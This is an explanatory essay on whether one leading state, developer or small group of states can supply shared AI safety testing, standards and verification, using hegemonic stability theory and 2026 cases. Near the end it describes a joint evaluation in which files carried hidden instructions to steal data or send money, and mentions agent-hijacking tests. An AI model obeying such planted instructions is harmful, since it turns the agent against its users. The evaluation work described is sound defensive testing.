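# Whether a leading AI actor can supply shared safety infrastructure, and how its capacity could be assessed

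## What shared safety infrastructure is and who could supply it

Shared safety infrastructure, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), consists of testing services, standards and verification arrangements that one party provides and others rely on. Demand for it exists because a small number of firms, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, or frontier models, while most governments can only buy access to them. Researchers and officials disagree about whether one dominant government or developer could supply this infrastructure for everyone else, and about how anyone could tell beforehand whether it was able to.

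Malta is a small, clear example of the demand for shared safety infrastructure. In May 2026, under an agreement with OpenAI, the country set out to give its roughly 575,000 residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, once they finish a course developed by the University of Malta. A national authority hands out the subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus*. A minister responsible for the scheme might want to know how easily a user can get the model to help with fraud, whether its safeguards work as well in Maltese as in English, and whether the next update changes either answer. Finding out takes specialist staff, computing power and, for an unreleased model, the developer's permission. Governments that do this work meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and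 Science (the Network). Its ten members, as listed in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), include the European Union (EU) as a whole but no Maltese institute. In practice, the minister has to rely on tests run by others.

### Testing, standards and verification

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A testing service runs evaluations for others and gives them the results. For example (the figures are invented), Malta might learn that one version of OpenAI's model refused 97 out of 100 requests for help with phishing in English and 80 out of 100 in Maltese. That result applies only to the version, requests and date tested, and OpenAI can replace the model a week later.

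A standard is a written specification that many parties agree to follow, for instance on how to run a test or what to record about a model. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium that has brought together more than 280 organisations. One of its task groups writes "zero drafts", early texts that then go to standards bodies led by the private sector, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains. Whoever receives the finished standard still has to do the work it describes, and far fewer countries can do that than can help write standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assessed 24 countries from public information, found fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards in 16 of them, but fewer than 40 per cent had such arrangements for adversarial testing and safety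 auditing. These figures show which arrangements governments have set up but don't measure how well they work.

Verification means checking that another party's statements about its AI development are true, so that the recipient can rely on them. Suppose OpenAI tells Malta that the model its residents use is the same one that a government institute examined before release. A test score alone can't confirm this. Someone has to compare the two models or inspect records that the company would normally keep private. Verification is harder when the statement comes from a rival state, for example about how much computing power it used in a training run.

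All of this depends on access, because even excellent government testers can't assess a system they can't access. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a paper on diplomatic uses of AI, treats assessment, access and verification as separate parts of technical AI governance. It finds that poor access for outsiders limits governments' ability to scrutinise systems they already deploy.

Capacity is the ability to deliver a stated service at a stated quality and speed. A claim about capacity should therefore be specific enough to check, such as "Britain can test a new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks within two weeks, and a second team would reach the same finding." "Britain can test frontier models" is too vague because it leaves out what the models are tested for, how reliable the findings are, and how long the tests take.

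Recipients need capacity as well. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in the Global South, gives the example of a landslide prediction model, which is only as useful as the state's ability to get the warning from a dashboard to a village and then protect and rescue people. Similarly, a foreign test report is of no use to a ministry where nobody can act on it.

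### Public, club and private goods

Much of the argument about leading suppliers borrows from economics, where two properties of a good help explain who will pay for it. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rival if one party's use leaves less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply these two properties to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

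A published test method is a public good because it is neither excludable nor rival, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. For example, when the Network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, the AI Security Institute linked to the document on its website, where Maltese and Chilean officials can both read it.

A club good, such as a satellite network, is something many users can share at once, but its owner can exclude outsiders. A confidential test report is a club good. Once an institute has written one, another government can read it at almost no extra cost, but the institute and the developer decide who gets a copy.

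A private good is both excludable and rival. An evaluator's working hours are an example, because a specialist who spends a day testing a model in Maltese cannot spend that day testing it in Swahili. Blomquist and colleagues classify computing power, research funding and specialist staff as private goods.

The scheme's fourth category is common goods, which are rival but open to all, such as ocean fish. Published test questions arguably belong there, because anyone can use them, and once a developer has trained a model on them, a high score is less informative for everybody.

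Any real service is a bundle of these. To test a model for Malta, a supplier would apply a public method, spend private hours and produce a report that it might or might not share. A leader could therefore give its methods to the whole world almost for free, while each additional country that wants tests of its own, in its own language and for its own uses, takes staff away from something else. "Sharing safety work" can mean either, and the costs are very different. (Whether the level of protection depends on the largest contribution or on the smallest is a separate matter from who can use it.)

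The owner's choices can also change which type of good something is. NIST's testing centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and so made the findings a public good. A responsible tester would keep within a club any report that sets out exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards. Blomquist and colleagues describe a wider version of this tension, in which a state that shares safety research may strengthen a competitor because some of that research also makes AI systems more capable.

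### Ability, willingness and acceptance

Arguments about whether a leading AI actor is fit to supply shared safety infrastructure often fail to distinguish between its ability to do the work, its willingness to do it for others, and others' readiness to accept the results. Events in 2026 showed that these do not always occur together.

A safety body's ability to test models depends on access as well as skill. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in late August. Days later, the American developer Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, which had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee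 chair that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. If the report is right, a foreign institute's ability to test American models now depends on a decision by the US government.

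Willingness to supply can change within two weeks. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced that it was extending Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The ban was later lifted (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The order covered models, not testing services, but a foreign evaluator who depended on live access would have lost it too. The same government also advertises the export of "its full technology stack, from chips to models to standards" on the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

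Recipients decide whether to accept shared safety infrastructure, and Chile shows why they might hesitate. In November 2026 its science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI to train civil servants and explore uses of the company's tools in public services. Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reported that the agreement is non-binding and commits Chile to no purchases. OpenAI announced that a US Department of Commerce export programme supports the partnership. NIST is part of the same department. A Chilean official could consider NIST's engineers first-rate and still wonder whether to trust their assessment of a product that their own department promotes.

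Chilean critics have voiced a more general form of this worry. In Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), Claudia López of the national AI research centre warned that public institutions could lose their own capacities if they depend on one company. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a firm that California's attorney general had just sued over alleged safety failures in its model tests.

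Membership in the Network does not guarantee a role in running its joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the records of those tests. In every exercise, the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya, a member, gained influence over the design of the tests but had no documented role in running them. The tools worked less well in some languages than in others, and the members best placed to notice this had the least control over the tools. The records cannot show whether this division of labour caused the weaker performance, or whether Kenya chose its part in it.

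### The candidate suppliers

A state can lead in AI by hosting computing power, employing the best researchers, attracting investment or being home to the firms with the strongest models. The United States and China lead on most of these measures. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* puts their combined share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90 per cent, and counts 73 cutting-edge models from the two countries in 2024 against 13 from everywhere else. Scholars of international relations call a dominant state a hegemon. Whether the United States is a hegemon in AI, or only the stronger of two leaders, is debatable.

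A developer can lead in capability, computing power or market position without leading in all three. OpenAI leads in users, with more than 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT, according to Chile's science minister, quoted by Infobae. But *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), a June essay on AI policy, called Anthropic's Fable 5 the leading frontier model. Neither kind of lead makes a firm or country good at testing on behalf of others.

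The US government has the most power over the American developers, as the June order showed. In October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that "super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI.

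The US government's AI testing centre at NIST began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page says its mandate also includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", an unusual stated aim for a would-be neutral supplier.

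China is the other state with frontier developers under its jurisdiction. Since 2023 its regulators have required security assessments of generative AI services that could sway public opinion, so it has some experience making developers submit to checks. China is not a member of the Network.

UK AISI tests models from several developers, mostly before release, and publishes research and tools that others can use. It relies on American companies for the models themselves.

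The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act gives it legal powers to demand information from developers and to evaluate their models, while the British and American centres rely on voluntary agreements. Malta has no tester of its own, and the AI Office is the closest it has to one.

The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the models, the training records and much of the expertise, and they test their own systems before anyone else can. These three are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

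Private evaluators are companies and non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models by arrangement with developers. Like UK AISI, they can examine only what developers let them see. Their workload may soon grow. Hindustan Times reported that leading developers agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House in autumn 2026, to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

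### Five positions

The debate has five main positions. One is that a single leading state should supply these services, because only a dominant power has both the means and enough at stake to pay for what others will use for free. Another is that a small group of states should supply them, because the members could share the cost and monitor one another. Supporters of an international body think governments will trust results only from an institution that no single country controls. Others favor the leading developers because they already have the models, staff and computing power. The last position is that no leader can be trusted with the role, since it could exploit those who depend on it or withdraw. Leicht came close to this position when he concluded after the June order that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", though he was writing about access to models rather than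 tests of them.

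## Hegemonic stability theory and the case for one leading state

The case for letting one leading state supply shared safety infrastructure draws on hegemonic stability theory, an international relations theory that began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In its simplest form, the theory is that the world economy stays open and stable only while one dominant country keeps it so.

### Kindleberger's stabiliser

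Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped to plan American aid to Europe after the Second World War, made the case for one leading state in *The World in Depression* (1973). He believed that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because no country would take on three tasks. Eichengreen and DeLong quote these from the book in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. The first was to keep a fairly open market for distress goods, which struggling producers have to sell off cheaply. The second was to make more long-term loans abroad when the world economy weakened. The third was to "discount" in a crisis, which means giving banks immediate cash for assets that they could otherwise turn into money only slowly.

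Each task costs the country that performs it and also benefits countries that contribute nothing. Cohen (2008) explains in *A Really Big Question* that Kindleberger saw stability as a public good for this reason, and that he expected the stabiliser to carry more than its share of the burden.

Kindleberger thought the system needed one country both able and willing to act as lender, and in the financial crisis of 1931 there was none. The crisis began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin because German banks held deposits there. London's merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, so the trouble reached London next, and then New York. A strong lender might have contained it early. Britain had played that part until 1913 but no longer had the money, and the United States had the money but did not accept the responsibility.

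Kindleberger wrote that the world economy needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer", but he did not consider a hegemon the only good option. In 1973 he saw three good outcomes: renewed American leadership, European leadership, or international institutions to which states had given up some of their sovereignty. He found the institutions the most attractive but, because they would be hard to build, perhaps the least likely.

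### Krasner, Gilpin and the self-interested leader

In Kindleberger's theory, the leader acts for the good of the whole system. The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin kept the idea of a leader but argued that it acts from a different motive.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, assumed that states care about national income, economic growth, social stability and political power, and asked how open trade affects each. In a very large, advanced state, open trade raises income and helps industries grow for as long as they stay ahead technologically. Such a state also depends less on trade than its partners do, so it can threaten to close its market with little harm to itself. Small states depend more on trade, but they gain so much income from it that they are likely to trade openly anyway. Krasner therefore predicted that trade would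 be most open while a hegemon was rising. He thought that many small, highly developed states might also trade openly without a hegemon, but that a few very large states at unequal levels of development would probably not, because the less advanced ones would be too exposed.

Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), was more interested in how such orders end. In Cohen's summary, powerful states build an order that serves their own interests. Rising powers then try to change its rules for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose by doing so. On this account, stability should last until a serious challenger appears.

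Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980, though he disagreed with it. In his summary, international rules are likely to be most precise and best obeyed when a single country dominates, and they should weaken if that country's power declines.

These versions of the theory imply different things about AI testing. Kindleberger's leader would test the model that Malta gives its residents because someone has to. Krasner's would test it if doing so helped to sell American AI or made Malta more dependent on it. Gilpin would expect China to contest American testing standards as soon as it stood to gain more from new standards than it would lose in the dispute.

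### Why one state might pay for everyone

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains how a self-interested leader could serve others. States often fail to provide a public good because each would rather leave it to the others. Olson described an exception, the privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to bear its full cost alone.

Suppose that a testing programme costs 100 a year and publishes all its results (the numbers are invented). The leading state gains 150 a year from it, and nine other states gain 20 each. If the leader pays for everything, it still comes out 50 ahead, so it has a self-interested reason to fund the programme even though the other nine pay nothing. None of the nine would spend 100 to gain 20, so without the leader there would probably be no programme.

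Suppose the leader's gain then falls to 80, perhaps because its own developers now run most of the tests themselves. Paying alone would leave it 20 worse off, so it stops, and the programme ends even though it would still be worth 260 a year to the ten states together. They could save the programme if the leader paid 64 and the others paid 4 each, which would leave every state 16 better off than without it. But each of the nine would gain more if it kept its 4 and someone else made up the difference, so each has a reason not to pay. A country that relies on the leader's tests therefore needs to know both how good they are and what the leader gains from them.

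The leader's interests also determine what the programme covers. Suppose testing in Maltese and other small languages would add 30 to the cost, and would be worth 5 to the leader and 10 to each of the nine others. The total benefit would be 95, but a leader paying alone would have no reason to add the tests, because it would spend 30 to gain 5.

The leader might try to make the others contribute. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, used a simple model of exchange rates to show why a large state may be bad at this. In the model, a country that devalues its currency taksome output from its trading partner but damages the monetary stability they share, and each country bears that damage in proportion to its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a devaluation shifts 20 units of output and does 100 units of damage. A country with a tenth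 of the world's output gains 20 and bears 10 of the damage, so it devalues. Its large partner could win back the 20 by devaluing too, but would bear another 90 of damage, so it does not retaliate. It would do better to pay the small country 15 not to devalue. Hegemons in this model pay for cooperation because punishment hurts them more than it hurts the offender, although Eichengreen notes that a large state might still punish someone to build a reputation.

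The result applies only partly to AI. A leader that wants others to adopt its testing standard may find it easier to offer them free tests than to penalise them. But punishing free riders requires almost nothing of the leader when the benefit is a club good, such as a confidential test report, because the leader can withhold it.

### How the theory has fared against history

Krasner tested his argument on six periods, measuring openness by tariffs, by trade as a share of national income, and by how much trade stayed within regional blocs. The argument accounted for three of the six periods.

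| Period | Trade | Leading state | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closing modestly | Britain, starting to decline | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain, declining further | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, newly the strongest | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, dominant | Yes |
| 1960–mid-1970s | Opening | United States, in relative decline | No |

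Even the first period fits the theory imperfectly. The American economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, and Britain could not tempt or force the United States to lower its tariffs. The open system of the nineteenth century extended only to places where Britain had influence.

In the cases that don't fit, policy lagged behind power. Britain stayed open to trade after its lead had shrunk, and the United States stayed closed for years after it had become the strongest economy. Krasner attributed the delays to the domestic effects of earlier policies. Free trade had strengthened Britain's exporters and bankers, who defended it, and had weakened the farmers who might have opposed it. In the United States, a century of protection had created industries that depended on it, and congressional committees tended to settle disputes between them by raising tariffs for everyone. It took the Depression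 to shift power over tariffs to the president, and a world war to make the country a leader. Krasner concluded that states seem to need an outside shock before they make such changes.

This amendment makes the theory more believable but less useful for prediction. If a state can have the means to lead but not do so for twenty years, other countries can infer little from its power alone about when help will arrive. Keohane (1997), in *Problematic Lucidity*, judged that Krasner had not adequately answered his own question, but credited the article with prompting research that greatly improved understanding of the subject. The interwar years are the most worrying precedent for anyone hoping that a leading AI power will provide safety testing, and Krasner's explanation suggests that the leader might do so only after a disaster.

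The evidence from monetary history is also mixed. Britain officially adopted the gold standard in 1821 and remained almost alone on it for half a century, while the United States and France used both gold and silver. Other countries began to follow in the 1870s, after silver discoveries threatened them with inflation. The London price of silver, which had stayed within two percentage points of its 1814 level until 1870, fell by a quarter over the next twenty years. Eichengreen grants that Britain's example and London's financial markets encouraged other countries to adopt gold, but he finds that they had their own reasons for doing so and adapted the standard to their own needs.

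At the 1922 Genoa conference, Britain shaped the resolutions on the new monetary system even though it was in decline and influential American officials opposed parts of its plan. The United States sent no official delegation. Eichengreen infers that planning and effort can partly make up for a lack of economic power. This is hopeful for a country such as Britain today, which has a good AI testing institute but few frontier developers.

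The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund, supports the theory best. The American plan would have given the fund $5 billion and the British plan $26 billion, and the final charter provided for $8.8 billion, much closer to the American figure. Yet Britain won surprisingly large concessions on the design of the system. Eichengreen also found that a hegemon's efforts to stabilise the system tend to weaken its ability to keep doing so, so an arrangement that works well under one dominant country may not last.

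Kindleberger himself later listed American leadership as only one possible reason why the years after 1945 went better than those after 1918, alongside the growth of economic knowledge (*The 1930s and the 1980s*, 1988). With just two hegemons to study, historians can't easily separate the effects of leadership from those of economic knowledge. Keohane and the political scientist Duncan Snidal went further and argued that several states could together do what a hegemon does.

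### The case for a leading state in AI

A hegemon might still be the best available supplier, even though the historical record doesn't show that one is necessary. Kindleberger's third task, acting in a crisis, has the clearest counterpart in AI safety. If someone finds a way to make a popular model help with cyberattacks, every country where people use that model faces the danger on the same day. Somebody has to confirm the finding, warn other governments and get the developer to fix the model. A single government can start at once, whereas a group may first have to agree on what to do and who pays. During the euro crisis, Eichengreen and DeLong complained of this problem in the EU, where more than two dozen states struggled to reach a consensus while the crisis moved much faster.

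A national government can also order its agencies to work together. CAISI chairs a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the taskforce includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for energy, defence and homeland security. Evaluators may need secret knowledge of how weapons work to judge whether a model could help someone build one. These agencies already hold some of that knowledge and would be reluctant to give it to an international body.

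The third advantage is access to developers. The centre's agreements give it privileged access to models before and after release. They also waive the terms of service, so its evaluators can try to break a model's safeguards. A foreign government could ask for the same terms, but it has much less power over the developers than the US government does.

Finally, the United States has its own reasons to want the tests done. Its companies build many of the most capable models and its citizens and agencies use them heavily, so it would probably be among the first to suffer from a serious accident. It may gain enough from avoiding one to pay for the testing by itself, like the leader in Olson's privileged group. On AI safety, Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power acting alone could provide a global public good, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its interests and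 preserve its technological lead. But they warn that great powers which decide alone may intensify the race between them, and so reduce the benefit to everyone else.

American policy documents give some idea of which goods such a leader would choose to supply. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. It asks for evaluations related to national security, for research on Chinese frontier models, and for American pressure in standards bodies in favour of approaches to governance that promote innovation. In March 2026, the testing centre gave five areas of focus:

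- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

One of its goals was to lead evaluations of both American and foreign frontier models.

This list does not include testing for other governments. But the centre has produced material they can use, including draft guidelines on automated evaluations and openly available code for testing whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). The centre needed these for its own work anyway. The taskforce, by contrast, passes its findings to partners within the American national security community, so a Maltese official may never see them.

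The aim of promoting American AI abroad could change this, since a foreign ministry might be more willing to buy a model after a thorough test in its own language. Krasner's self-interested leader would then pay for the test as a cost of the sale. But the same motive would give a buyer such as Chile more reason to doubt the result.

A leading state's domestic politics can also shape its standards. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. A country that relied on the framework to assess a chatbot's effect on elections would have had no say in that decision.

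### Whether AI has a dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory assumes that one state is dominant. Krasner measured dominance by comparing the leading country with the runner-up. In 1950, the American economy was about three times as large as the Soviet one. In 1880, Britain's economy was only about four-fifths the size of the American one, but its share of world trade was 2.2 times that of France, the next largest. A hegemon can evidently trail on one measure if it is far enough ahead on others.

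The European Council on Foreign Relations credits the United States and China together with 90 per cent of supercomputing capacity, but whether either dominates depends on how that share is split. In a hypothetical split of 70 per cent for the United States and 20 for China, the American lead would be 3.5 to 1, wider than Britain ever had in trade. In a hypothetical split of 50 to 40, it would be 1.25 to 1, almost exactly the American lead in world trade in 1928. Krasner doubted that the United States was then strong enough to open the world economy.

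Computing power is also an imperfect guide to who can test models, because a country may use nearly all its chips to train models and serve customers, leaving few for evaluators. A better measure for a testing service is how long the best Chinese models take to match the best American ones. With a six-month lag, American evaluators could study a dangerous new capability and warn others well before a Chinese developer offered it, but with a six-week lag they might have only just finished their report by then.

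Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove much of the leader's advantage in access. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, release their models this way. American evaluators can examine these models without the developer's permission, and NIST's slides describe "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Evaluators in any other country with enough skill and computing power can examine them too. The American government also can't withdraw a model if the tests go badly. The slides report that Chinese models proved much more vulnerable to agent hijacking than American ones, which is a useful security finding but doesn't measure how far Chinese models lag in capability.

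Experts have misjudged dominance before. The American share of world output fell from about a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in the mid-1970s, and most specialists concluded that American hegemony was ending. Cohen, one of those specialists, recounts that the decline had mostly levelled off by the end of the 1980s, and that Krasner and Keohane both later admitted they had been wrong. Anyone judging dominance in AI has a much shorter record than the decades of trade and income statistics these specialists had, and a single new model can change the ranking.

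If China is close enough to count as a second leader, the theory becomes less encouraging. Krasner expected a few large states at unequal levels of development to close themselves off from one another. Kindleberger's fears in 1973 included two powers competing for leadership, and two powers that each held a veto and achieved nothing.

Olson's example shows how rivalry could have this effect. Suppose that one of the nine other states is a rival, and that its use of the published results costs the leader 60 a year in lost advantage. The leader's gain then falls from 150 to 90, which is less than the 100 it would have to pay. It can keep the full 150 by sharing the results only with the other eight states. The programme then survives as a club good, but it excludes the rival, whose models may be as dangerous as the leader's.

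## The case for a small group of states

If rivalry or decline leads a dominant state to stop paying for shared safety work, a few states could still pay for it together. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) gave the best-known argument for why they might. He assumed, as pessimists about world politics do, that states are rational and selfish, and tried to show that they can still cooperate without a hegemon.

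### How cooperation can outlast a hegemon

Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony. States are in harmony when each helps the others just by pursuing its own interests. They cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise clash. Disputes between governments over AI therefore don't show that cooperation is impossible, since governments in harmony would not need to cooperate.

The obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In AI, the players might be two states whose testers have each found dangerous flaws in their own country's models. Each state can warn the other or keep quiet. Keohane scores the outcomes from 1 to 4, with 4 the best. If both warn, each scores 3, and if both keep quiet, each scores 2. If only one warns, it scores 1, because it has embarrassed its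 own developers and learned nothing, while the quiet state scores 4. Each state does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so both keep quiet and score 2 when they could have scored 3 by warning each other.

The calculation changes if the two states expect to deal with each other again. A state that keeps quiet gains one point today. If the other state then keeps quiet too, the first loses a point in every later round, so after two later rounds it is worse off overall. Keohane drew on Robert Axelrod's work on "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Axelrod found that the strategy does well in many situations if the players care enough about the future. A government that expects the next AI breakthrough to settle the contest for good has little reason to care about later rounds.

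States also have to notice when a partner cheats, which is easier in a small group. When Keohane was writing, seven leaders attended the main economic summits, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of advanced economies, had 24 members. He thought both groups were small enough for governments to watch and react to one another.

Institutions make this easier still. Keohane called them international regimes, meaning the principles, rules and procedures that shape what states expect of one another in some area. A regime lowers transaction costs, the effort and expense of reaching an agreement. Once governments have agreed on basic rules and a regular place to meet, they don't need to renegotiate them for each new problem. For example, a group that has already agreed how to test models for cyberattacks could add tests for fraud with less effort than a group starting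 from nothing.

A regime also supplies information, which Keohane considered its most important function. He borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market, where sellers know whether a car is any good but buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car and owners of good ones may refuse to sell. A government that vouches for its own developers' models is in the seller's position. A regime can help by setting standards for judging the government's conduct, and sometimes by employing staff who give every member the same information. Keohane added that secretive governments find it harder to convince partners of their commitment, so openness can be an advantage in bargaining. The American taskforce that shares its findings only within the national security community gives up some of this advantage.

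Finally, a regime discourages cheating by linking one dispute to many others. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, a country that discriminated against one partner's goods broke a rule that mattered to all the members, and the rules justified retaliation.

Keohane conceded that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Mistrust and difficult bargaining make a regime useful, but they also make one hard to set up. A hegemon may have to create it, as the United States did with the International Monetary Fund, or a severe crisis may push states to do so, as happened with the International Energy Agency in the 1970s. Once a regime is running, officials know their foreign counterparts, and members have information they would lose if it collapsed. Keohane used this to explain why cooperation did not collapse at once when American dominance declined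 in the 1970s, though he acknowledged that the trade and monetary regimes weakened. His theory is therefore more encouraging for a testing network that already exists than for one governments have yet to build.

Keohane also warned that when states share research, weak ones have the most to gain and the least to give, so they are keen to join but have less reason to fund research themselves. Without the strong states, he wrote, the whole enterprise will fail. Shared AI testing is similar enough to shared research for this warning to apply.

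### Snidal and the k-group

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), Snidal questioned whether a hegemon was needed even at the start. He distinguished a version of the theory with a benevolent leader from one with a coercive leader. Both versions assume that the benefit is a public good and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. Snidal thought that the first assumption limited the cases the theory covers and that the second was probably false, so the theory could be wrong even in those cases.

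His alternative relies on the k-group, the smallest set of actors that gains from supplying a public good even if nobody else pays. Olson's privileged group is the case in which one actor is enough. Take the earlier testing programme, which costs 100 a year, once the leader's gain has fallen to 80 while each of the nine other states gains 20. With one partner, the leader would only break even, because the two would gain 100 between them. With two partners, the three together gain 120 from a programme that costs 100. They could divide the cost like this:

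| State | Gain from the tests | Payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Each of the two partners | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Each of the seven others | 20 | 0 | 20 |

All ten states are better off with the programme than without it, but the seven that pay nothing do better than the three that pay. Each of the nine smaller states would therefore prefer two of the others to be the partners, and there are 36 possible pairs. The leader has a reason to hold out too. Six of the smaller states would also gain 120 together, so they could run the programme without the leader, which would then gain its 80 without paying. If every state waits for another to volunteer, the programme may never start.

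Once the three states have started, they are more likely to stay together. If one partner stops paying, the other two gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to end the programme is believable. The partner might save 15 in the first year if the others cover its share, but it would lose 5 in every later year. It would be worse off overall if the programme would otherwise have lasted more than three further years.

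Spreading the cost across all ten states would be fairer but would weaken this threat. In the earlier arrangement, the leader paid 64 and the others paid 4 each. A state that withheld its 4 could expect the programme to continue, because the other nine would still gain 240 from it. A small group can therefore be more stable than a large one, even though its members pay more.

The three could also deal with free riders by turning the results into a club good, available only to members. Outsiders would then have a reason to pay a fee to join. Keohane noted that many regimes do something similar. For example, only members of the International Energy Agency are entitled to oil under its emergency sharing scheme. But a state that could not afford the fee would not get warnings about models its citizens use, and an attacker there could still use those models against the members.

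Snidal also argued that a hegemon's decline might even leave states better off overall, with the benefits shared more fairly. The earlier example of tests in Maltese and other small languages partly shows how. A leader paying alone would not add these tests, because they cost 30 and are worth only 5 to it. But they are worth 10 to each of the other states, so the leader and three smaller states would together gain 35 from them. Once the leader needs its partners' money, it also has to consider what they want tested.

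Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported Snidal's claim that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but called his defence of it ill-founded and offered a different model.

### The Network's joint tests

The closest thing to such a group in AI testing is the Network, which governments established in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, a change MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science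 of measurement and announced that the United Kingdom would coordinate the group. "Measurement" commits the members to less than "safety" did, because two governments can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking without agreeing on what to do about the result.

The members have published three joint testing exercises. The third tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the United Kingdom leading the part on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part. The participants assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, mostly by adapting public tests. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction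 to steal data or send money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly, for instance because several people in the address book had the same name.

Native speakers checked translations of the tasks into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore then gave the tasks to two AI models acting as agents, with simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Human annotators checked these verdicts, and the "discrepancy rate" measured how often they disagreed with the judge model. The rate matters to anyone hoping to test in many languages at low cost, because a judge model that is reliable in English but not in Telugu could pass an unsafe agent.

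Seah and colleagues say the exercise was meant to improve testing methods more than to rank models, and many of its lessons are practical. Tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the software tools that went with them were harder, because the participants had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. When a language model simulated the tools, their responses varied between runs, so the team wrote the tools by hand. The participants had also learned from the second exercise, which used only one judge model and so gave them nothing to compare it with.

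A tester in Malta can use these lessons too. But the report identifies the models only as A to D, so a Maltese official cannot tell from it whether a particular product is safe to give to residents.

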